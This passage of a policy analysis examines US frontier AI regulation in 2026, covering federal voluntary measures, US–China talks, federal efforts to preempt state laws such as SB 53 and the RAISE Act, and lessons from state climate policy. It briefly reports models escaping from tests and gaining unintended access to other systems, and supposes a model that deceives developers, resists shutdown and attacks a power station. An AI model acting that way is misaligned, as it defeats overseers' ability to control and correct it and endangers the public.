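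If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires an audit. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies' dates are only promises, whereas Illinois can fine companies that don't comply.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Under Biden, the United States had helped lead international work on AI safety, and in November 2024 it convened a network of government safety institutes in San Francisco. The Trump administration broke with that approach in Paris, and again at the UN in September 2025, when Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

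A year later, Trump took up the subject directly with China, through the dialogue and incident channel that he and Xi agreed on in Washington. If a model from one country accidentally attacked systems in the other, officials could use the channel to explain the accident before the other side treated it as deliberate, though the channel would not make such accidents less likely.

The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts of their leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the phrase Chinese experts had used in 2021. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement issued after the talks contained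 this agreement.

Bessent's version of the November agreement would cover much more than Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House recorded Biden's understanding in writing, while neither government has published a text of the newer agreement, so it is hard to interpret and impossible to verify. The US now does less diplomacy on AI safety with its allies and at the UN. Its talks with China have become more regular but have not yet produced a known limit on either side.

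### The case that the retreat was nearly complete

Little federal AI safety policy remains by the strictest measure, which is what the government can compel. No federal law requires a frontier developer to test its models for catastrophic risks, report the results or disclose that a model has escaped. Trump ended the one duty that came close to such a requirement and ruled out licensing. All the later measures are voluntary, including the hacking tests, the CAISI agreements and the accord. The administration has also tried to stop states from filling the gap, notably through Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

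Secrecy further weakens the voluntary measures. If a company refuses to give the NSA a model, or releases one despite the agency's alarming findings, the public may never know. SB 53 at least requires the developers it covers to publish their frameworks.

This argument overstates how strict Biden's policy was, however. His administration also relied on voluntary commitments, and the reporting duty gave it no power to stop a release, so there was no strict rule to abandon. It is also wrong to treat companies' consent as worthless, because those that want government contracts or good relations with the White House have reasons to cooperate.

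### The case that mostly the vocabulary changed

The other view is that officials stopped saying "safety" but continued much of the work. CAISI tests models for several of the same dangers as its predecessor did and has more than doubled the number of participating companies. The June order brought in the NSA, which has far more resources than NIST and knows more about hacking. After the incidents of 2026, the White House asked for outside auditors and board oversight, neither of which Biden's reporting duty included. Some of the old vocabulary also returned in the accord, which holds every company responsible for developing its technology "safely", in a passage quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

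The change was only partly one of vocabulary. The federal government still largely deals with the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks under other names, but it no longer deals with misinformation and discrimination because no security programme took over the work the administration dropped.

Loss of control is a harder case, since it is a danger to national security but does not need an enemy. The main federal measures have treated it unevenly:

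| Measure | Dangers covered | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Possible penalties under the Defense Production Act |
| CAISI's agreements, since August 2024 | Abilities relevant to national security | No legal penalty |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Cyberattacks | No legal penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, misaligned models, unintended access to other systems | No legal penalty |
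| Task force's planned reporting system | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | No penalty announced |

Unlike Biden's order, the June order did not explicitly cover models that evade human control. A model that deceived its developers and resisted shutdown would not have been covered unless it was also very good at hacking. The Action Plan's research on control is a partial exception, but research places no demand on a company about to release a model. From January 2025 to September 2026, the administration therefore used no prominent measure to ask developers to guard against loss of control itself.

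Loss of control returned to federal policy after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped from tests. The accord's clause on unintended access closely describes those incidents. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of its three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Officials had dropped most of the earlier work on loss of control, and took it up again when the incidents made it difficult to ignore. This timing counts against the claim that they had only changed the vocabulary.

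They have done so without again requiring companies to do anything. Heron's new owners, who do only what the law requires, could decline to sign the accord, withhold the model from CAISI and the NSA, and not tell any federal official if it escaped. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027. Even if it then recommends turning the accord into law, only Congress can make the commitments binding on a company like theirs.

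## Whether Washington can override the state laws

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, because Article VI of the US Constitution gives priority to federal statutes, and an order is not a statute. An order could still displace state law if Congress had given an agency the power to override it through regulations, but no federal statute clearly gives any agency that power over frontier model safety.

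Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws changed no developer's duties by itself. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws. *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, lists three steps before a state law is affected: the Commerce Department refers the law to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The first step turned out to be optional, since the Justice Department went to court over a Colorado law before Commerce had published its list of targets, but the Justice Department still needs a judge to agree with it.

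### Ceilings and floors

Congress can pass a law with a clause specifying which state laws it overrides. Even without such a clause, a court can find that federal law overrides a state law because a company cannot obey both, because the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or because Congress has regulated the field so thoroughly that it left states no room.

Implied preemption is a weak threat to the frontier laws at present, because they have no binding federal safety duty to conflict with. A developer can take part in the voluntary federal tests and still comply with New York's law. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), argues that a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell could let federal agencies occupy the whole field. The bill would write CAISI into statute and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices.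 His argument seems optimistic, since a state duty can hardly conflict with voluntary advice.

An express clause could do much more, and its effect depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as California does. Heron then attacks the power station by itself, and its developer finds out on 10 January 2028. If the federal law is a floor, the company must report to New York by 13 January and to the federal government by 25 January. If it is a ceiling, New York's deadline no longer applies and the company has until 25 January to report to anyone. Either version would be an improvement in the 47 states that have no frontier law.

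### The proposals in Congress

Congress has considered preemption repeatedly since 2025. In June of that year, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the federal budget bill. The moratorium would not have created any federal safety duty. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz was among the 99, so not all of them oppose every form of preemption.

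Supporters tried again that autumn, seeking a clause in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the clause, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They included those of Republican states such as Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana. The clause also failed, and Trump signed his order two weeks after the letter.

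In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended the framework by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic states, with the RAISE Act as one example. The label fits Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination better than it fits the RAISE Act, which is about weapons and escaped models. The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would preempt state laws conflicting with its own provisions.

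The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its federal duties, which closely resemble California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, which the draft, like California's law, defines by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the draft's maximum penalty is $1 million a day, so a developer that went 30 days without publishing a framework could owe $30 million. California might count the same delay as a single violation and seek $1 million.

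In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A document from Trahan's office says that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would enforce the federal standards instead. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling.

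The draft would not override state laws that apply to businesses generally or that govern the use of a model after release. The first exception would probably let the states' suits against OpenAI continue, including California's and the eight coordinated consumer protection suits of 14 October described in Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. The exception for released models is harder to interpret. New York could argue that a report about an attack by a released model concerns use, not development, so its 72-hour deadline would still apply. Trahan's office evidently disagrees, and a court might have to decide.

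The bargain drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. WLF reports that a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, and that Anthropic argued any preemption should be read narrowly, with doubts resolved in favour of the states. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, but in mid-September no bill had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

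Two House proposals released on 19 November, after the midterm elections, would instead keep stricter state rules. The table shows how each of the main proposals would have affected New York's 72-hour report if it had become law while the RAISE Act was in effect.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New York's 72-hour report |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | Unenforceable, with no federal duty in its place |
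| Defence bill clause, autumn 2025 | Preempts state laws on the risks of AI | Displaced |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preempts laws that impose "undue burdens" | Depends on whether Congress finds 72 hours unduly burdensome |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Preempts conflicting laws | Arguably survives, since a company that reports within 72 hours also meets any longer federal deadline |
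| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Preempts laws on model development for three years | Probably replaced by a federal duty for three years |
| House proposals of 19 November 2026 | Stricter state rules survive | Survives if the federal deadline is longer |

A federal floor is easy to apply to deadlines, because 72 hours is plainly stricter than 15 days, but harder to apply to duties of different kinds. If Congress required federal testing but no audit, a developer could argue that Illinois's audit requirement is different from the federal rule but not stricter, and courts would have to decide.

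### The lawsuits so far

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the litigation task force on 9 January 2026 in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The memo lists possible grounds, including that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it.

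xAI, not the federal government, started the main cases. It has challenged three state AI laws:

| State law | Suit | Federal involvement |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, on training data | xAI sued in December 2025 | None reported |
| Colorado's AI Act, on algorithmic discrimination | xAI sued on 9 April 2026 | The Justice Department moved to intervene on 24 April |
| Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools | xAI sued in July 2026 | The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August |
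| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act | None reported | None reported |

Colorado's law was the only state law that Trump's order mentioned. The Justice Department (2026) intervened in a lawsuit against it, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says the intervention appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. The state has since repealed the law and adopted narrower rules.

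WLF counts this as the task force's first victory, but Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the department did not say whether the task force was behind the intervention. The win was also easy, because Colorado's own legislators had already delayed the law and its governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to preempt state laws like it. The result is little evidence of how California would fare if it defended SB 53 in full, and the equal protection argument would not work against a law that doesn't deal with discrimination.

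In the court fight over Minnesota's nudify ban, the Justice Department argued that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. It took no side on whether the judge should block the law, so its support for xAI was more limited than the headline of Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, suggests.

No federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act seems to have followed by early December 2026. Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, did ask the Commerce Department on 19 February to put the RAISE Act on its list, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. In their letter, which Evans's office published, they warned that a patchwork of "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent" state rules threatened American leadership. In November the Justice Department created another AI task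 force, but that one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The objection from interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not unduly burden such commerce even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Critics of state AI laws rely on it because a model is the same product everywhere, so if California makes a developer change its testing, customers in Texas get the changed model too.

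The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. California produces hardly any of the pork it eats, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls how businesses operate elsewhere. They did not claim that California favoured its own farmers. The court ruled against them, refusing to adopt such a broad rule because many ordinary state laws affect businesses in other states.

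Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, replies in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the doctrine is narrower now but "far from dormant". The firm has a point, because a majority of the justices in *Ross* kept an older test that lets a court strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

SB 53 should do fairly well on that test. It treats Californian and outside developers alike, and several of the companies it burdens are Californian. It mainly requires writing, publishing and reporting, which cost little compared with training a frontier model, and it is meant to prevent mass casualties. A challenger would have a better case if California applied the law to a company that trained a model entirely in another state and had no customers in California. New York's registration duty avoids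 this problem because it depends on activity in the state.

Dropping the release ban probably made the RAISE Act easier to defend. A developer barred from releasing a model in New York might have had to hold it back nationally, a much heavier burden than sending the state a report.

### The objection from compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. A compelled-speech objection is a greater threat to the frontier laws because nearly everything they require is disclosure. The objection also appears in Trump's order, which requires the Commerce Department's list to include state laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment.

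xAI's suit over AB 2013 is the closest test so far. The law requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. xAI says its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", and calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). By April 2026 the case had reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes.

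The trade secret argument applies poorly to SB 53, which lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. The forced speech argument applies better. Courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product, and much stricter when the state makes it express opinions on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its estimate of catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a controversial subject.

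California could reasonably reply that a model's release date and test results are facts, and that SB 53 doesn't dictate what a company must think about them. A developer that considers the danger remote can say so in its framework. Incident reports are also less like forced public speech than what a company must post on its website, because they go confidentially to an emergency office. If a court accepted the objection, the published frameworks and risk summaries would be more vulnerable than the incident reports.

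So far, nobody with an obvious interest in making this argument against SB 53 has made it in court. xAI has sued three states, but it responded to SB 53 by publishing a framework that it says complies with the law.

### Conditions on federal money

The order also puts pressure on states through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. As far as federal law allows, the Commerce Department must declare states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the programme's non-deployment funds, the money not needed for building networks. Other agencies must consider whether to attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants.

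Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but the Supreme Court requires them to be clear, related to the purpose of the spending and not so severe that states have no real choice. An agency also needs authority from Congress for any condition it adds. Reporting an escaped AI model has little obvious connection to rural internet access. The order directs Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens the networks and the applications that depend on them, but a court might find that connection contrived.

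Even a lawful funding condition would not repeal SB 53. California could give up the money, or it could keep the law and agree not to enforce it. Under the order, agencies may offer grants to states that sign a binding agreement not to enforce their AI laws during the grant period. If California signed one, SB 53 would remain in force unchanged, but developers would have less reason to obey it without enforcement.

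The threat seems to have deterred few legislators. In June, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, including bills from Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois act, called her state "pretty independent". The article found no indication that the White House had withheld any money under the order.

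### Agency rules

The plan gives roles to two federal agencies, but their authority to carry them out is doubtful. The order directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to consider a federal reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The standard would target the kind of reporting duty that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose. But the FCC's powers come from a communications statute, and an AI model is not obviously a communications service. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court rejected the commission's attempt to override state laws on municipal broadband, a subject much closer to its usual work.

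The FCC's step also depends on Commerce, because the FCC's 90 days to act start when Commerce publishes its list of onerous laws. The list was due on 11 March 2026, which would have given the FCC until 9 June to begin. As of 22 June, according to WLF, Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, also acted late. On 1 July it proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to satisfy state laws (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The statement's main example was the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

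The proposal also drew free speech objections. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the commission's 1978 attempt to restrict advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers. The proposal is also a weak basis for overriding the frontier laws, because a policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law, and SB 53 does not ask a model to give false answers. Heron's developer can report an attack to New York within 72 hours without changing any of Heron's output.

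### The case for one national rule

The usual argument against state laws is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. That argument has some merit against a law like Colorado's, which covered many businesses that merely used AI, but little against the frontier laws, because they exempt smaller companies from most duties and define most terms the same way. A company can also meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest one.

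A stronger argument is that Congress has already overridden state rules on aviation, railways, and food and drug safety, as Thierer points out in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. An aircraft can't follow a different safety code in each state it crosses, and an AI model is available in every state at once. But federal regulators impose demanding standards in those industries, so the comparison supports replacing state rules with a serious federal system, not simply removing them.

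Catastrophic risk is also a national problem. A pathogen would spread across state lines, and federal agencies have expertise that a state emergency office lacks. California's influence also raises a democratic objection, because its legislature can affect how companies build models for the whole country, but people in other states cannot vote its members out.

### The case for state authority

The states' best argument is that they have acted and Congress has not. If a federal law stopped states from enforcing their rules without replacing them, Heron's developer would have no legal duty anywhere in the United States to assess whether the model could help with a pathogen. The attorneys general told Congress that AI changes quickly and states need to be able to respond.

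States can also build on one another's work, as Illinois did when it added an audit requirement. A federal ceiling on state rules in 2025 would have prevented anyone from finding out whether such audits work. Some advocates of light regulation accept the basic approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

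These arguments are compatible with a federal floor, which would use Washington's expertise, cover all fifty states and still let New York require faster reports. A ceiling is harder to justify, because it would need evidence that the three laws conflict in ways that cost large developers a lot. So far, their duties overlap much more than they conflict.

### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the new members want stricter AI regulation but that their bills must survive a presidential veto.

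To override a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach those numbers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Republican minority could stop a strict law before it reached Trump. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call. He has since signed the White House accord, which mentions possible legislation, so his position may have softened.

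The same deadlock protects the state laws, because Democrats can now refuse to pass a federal limit on how strict state rules can be, and Trump can veto a federal minimum standard. As long as neither side gives way, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law even if no one in Washington supports them.

A bargain could still end the dispute over preemption, because Trump wants to override the state laws and many Democrats want a strong federal one. Several federal proposals already go beyond anything the states require. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks including loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a kill switch for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Democrats might accept preemption in return for requirements like these. Cantwell, the senior Democrat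 on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for her to accept it if the standard is strong. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has also cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

Such a deal would be difficult because Trump and the Republican leaders would have to accept binding duties that they have so far resisted, and Democrats would have to overrule state legislators from their own party. Senator John Thune, the outgoing majority leader, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate bill, but in September he was unsure whether it would gain support. If Congress and the courts leave the state laws in place until 4 October 2027, Heron's developer will have to comply with all of those in force when it releases the model.

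## What state climate policy suggests about the laws' survival

American states have kept regulating greenhouse gases under a president who opposed it, and anyone who expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to last can point to that record. As an argument, the analogy runs like this:

1. When Washington withdrew from climate policy, states kept their own rules alive.
2. They could do so because they had legal authority, large markets and some support from the companies they regulated.
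3. The frontier AI laws have the same advantages.
4. The AI laws will therefore last too.

The first premise is true of some climate rules and false of others. California's car standards, the best-known example, have lost the most ground.

### The California waiver

In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles because it feared a patchwork of rules that manufacturers could not follow. It made an exception for California, which had begun controlling vehicle pollution ten years earlier. Judge Beryl Howell recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

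California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver each time it sets its own vehicle emission standards. The agency can refuse only if California was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or set standards inconsistent with the Clean Air Act's requirements for federal standards. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt standards identical to California's. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of them.

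The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and has fully refused only one. A 2009 waiver allowed the state's first limits on greenhouse gases from cars. Another, in 2013, covered a programme meant to cut carbon dioxide from new cars and light trucks by 34% between model years 2016 and 2025. In September 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the parts of the 2013 waiver that dealt with greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. Biden's EPA restored them two and a half years later, in March 2022.

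In 2025 the second Trump administration turned to the Congressional Review Act, a method that is much harder to reverse. The act lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. In February 2025 the EPA sent three recent waivers to Congress as "rules". The agency had always said that waivers were not rules, and both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian concluded that the act did not apply. The Senate voted to proceed anyway, and Trump signed the three resolutions on 12 June 2025. California lost its authority to phase out new petrol cars by 2035, to set sales quotas for cleaner trucks, and to enforce stricter limits on smog-forming gases from heavy vehicles.

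California and ten other states sued the same day. Vadum (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* that, at a February 2026 hearing, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested the states' argument was legally untested but also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted. The case was still pending in November.

The EPA then targeted older waivers, sending Congress four in June 2026, including those of 2009 and 2013, and two more in July. On 2 September Judge Howell blocked the June submissions, writing that the agency had invited her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" by calling the waivers rules in Congress while denying in court that it had reclassified them. Nine days later she also found the July submission, on ocean-going ships and harbour craft, improper (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending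 California auto emissions rules*). The administration has appealed against the first ruling, and in November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn it. By then the Senate had run out of time to vote on the four June waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California's older car standards therefore survive, but their future depends partly on a preliminary ruling.

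### The carmakers' agreements

Carmakers helped California when the EPA first withdrew the state's waiver. In July 2019, as the agency prepared to act, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with the state to keep reducing emissions whatever happened to the waiver. Volvo joined later. According to Howell's opinion, the companies had already invested in updating their fleets, and customers increasingly wanted electric cars.

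The industry was divided even then. General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration in court in 2019, and both lobbied for the 2025 repeal. In August 2025, after the repeal, four makers of heavy trucks sued to get out of a 2023 agreement to meet California's standards even if the state lost its authority. One plausible reason for the difference is that in 2019 a carmaker could expect the next president to restore the waiver, so stopping investment in cleaner cars was risky. After 2025, restoring the cancelled waivers would take an act of Congress or a court victory.

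AI developers would lose less than carmakers by changing course. A carmaker that has rebuilt a factory for electric cars can't easily recover the money, while Heron's developer could withdraw a published framework in an afternoon. Outside evaluations cost more to set up, but the developer could stop paying for them when the current contract ends. Support from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI helps the state laws now, but sunk costs will do little to preserve that support if Congress displaces the laws.

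### Carbon markets and federal lawsuits

The states' carbon markets have a better legal record than the car standards. In such a market, the state caps total emissions and requires companies to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell spare permits to those that can't.

A group of north-eastern states has run a carbon market for power stations, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, since 2009. It has lasted through Trump's first term and into his second, but its membership has changed with state politics. New Jersey left under a Republican governor and returned in 2020 under a Democrat. Virginia left at the end of 2023, and Pennsylvania abandoned its plan to join in a budget deal in November 2025. State governments can therefore undo state rules without federal intervention.

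California's carbon market opened in 2013 and covers about 80% of the state's emissions, including those from power, industry and transport fuels. The legislature extended it to 2030 in 2017, Trump's first year in office. The federal government sued in 2019 over the market's link with Quebec's, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy, and lost in the district court in 2020. Newsom signed another extension, to 2045, in September 2025, the same month he signed SB 53.

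In April 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to identify and stop state climate laws that burden energy production. Within weeks the Justice Department sued New York and Vermont over statutes that make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage, and sued Hawaii and Michigan to prevent them from suing oil companies. Eight months later, Trump's order against state AI laws followed much the same plan. The AI task force has so far been more cautious and has not sued over any of the three frontier laws.

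The carbon markets have lasted partly because, unlike the car standards, they don't need a federal waiver. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act don't need one either.

### How much state action achieved

A state rule can survive and still make up for little of what the federal government has dropped. The states that follow California's vehicle standards account for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles, and 25.4% of new registrations of heavy vehicles. If those states cut emissions from new cars by 34% and cars elsewhere did not change, average emissions from new cars nationwide would fall by about 13.5% (0.397 × 34%), two fifths of what the same standard would achieve if it applied everywhere.

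The true effect can be even smaller. If a federal standard limits the average emissions of a manufacturer's whole national fleet, a manufacturer that sells cleaner cars in California can sell dirtier ones in Texas. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) estimated that this shifting would cancel most of the reductions in new-car emissions that the states achieved. The problem shrinks when the federal standard is too weak to constrain manufacturers.

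The evidence is more favourable for the north-eastern carbon market (RGGI). Murray and Maniloff (2015), in *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?*, estimated that emissions in the region would have been 24% higher without the market. But it covers only power stations, and generators in neighbouring states outside the market can sell electricity into the region. California's market covers far more sectors, but the state produces only about 5% of national emissions.

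Estimates of the combined national effect are rough. In 2018 America's Pledge, a campaign led by Michael Bloomberg and California's then governor, Jerry Brown, projected that existing policies and market trends would bring US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2025. That is about two thirds of the cut needed to reach the lower end of the federal target that Trump had renounced, which was 26% to 28%. State policy accounts for only part of the projected cut, since the projection also counted cities, businesses and the replacement of coal by cheaper gas and renewable power.

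AI rules would spread further than car standards because a developer offers the same model in every state. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to provide information, whereas California's car standards require manufacturers to make cleaner cars.

### The climate-disclosure rulings

The closest legal parallel to SB 53 is a pair of climate laws that Newsom signed on 7 October 2023. Both require companies to publish information, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote one of them:

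- SB 253 covers companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California. They must report emissions from their own operations (known as Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). From 2027 they were also to report Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers, customers and others they don't control.
- SB 261 covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It requires a report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

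Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. A district judge refused to block either law, but the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered an appeal on the speech claim. On 9 November 2026, a day before the first emissions reports were due, a divided panel ruled that the state could enforce the Scope 1 and 2 requirements for now, but that the Scope 3 requirements and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

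The result depended on what kind of speech each law required. Courts apply a moderate test to commercial speech, which is broadly speech connected with a business transaction. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must advance it without going much further than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech. Few laws pass this test, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

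The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It compared them with "product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). It also relied on studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% under this kind of mandatory reporting.

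The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because it concerns other people's conduct, which companies can often only estimate, and because California had no relevant evidence that such reporting reduces emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 261 failed because it would require companies to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The court considered these subjective judgments on a politically contested subject.

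The ruling is preliminary, and either side could seek a rehearing or Supreme Court review. The district court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If not, the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed could be blocked too.

### SB 53 under the same reasoning

In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) advised legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments and to tie disclosures to products. The Ninth Circuit's ruling five months later drew a similar line, and SB 53 has duties on both sides of it.

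| Duty in SB 53 | Closest comparison | Prospects under the November ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Publish release date, languages and intended uses | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Good, because these are facts about a product on sale |
| Publish test results | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Fairly good, though a challenger could say that the choice of tests implies a view about danger |
| Publish the company's existing safety procedures | Social media companies' existing moderation policies | Fairly good |
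| Publish an assessment of catastrophic risk | SB 261's report on climate risk | Poor, if a court sees it as a prediction on a contested subject |
| Report incidents confidentially to the state | None in the two climate laws | Good, because the report is factual and not public |

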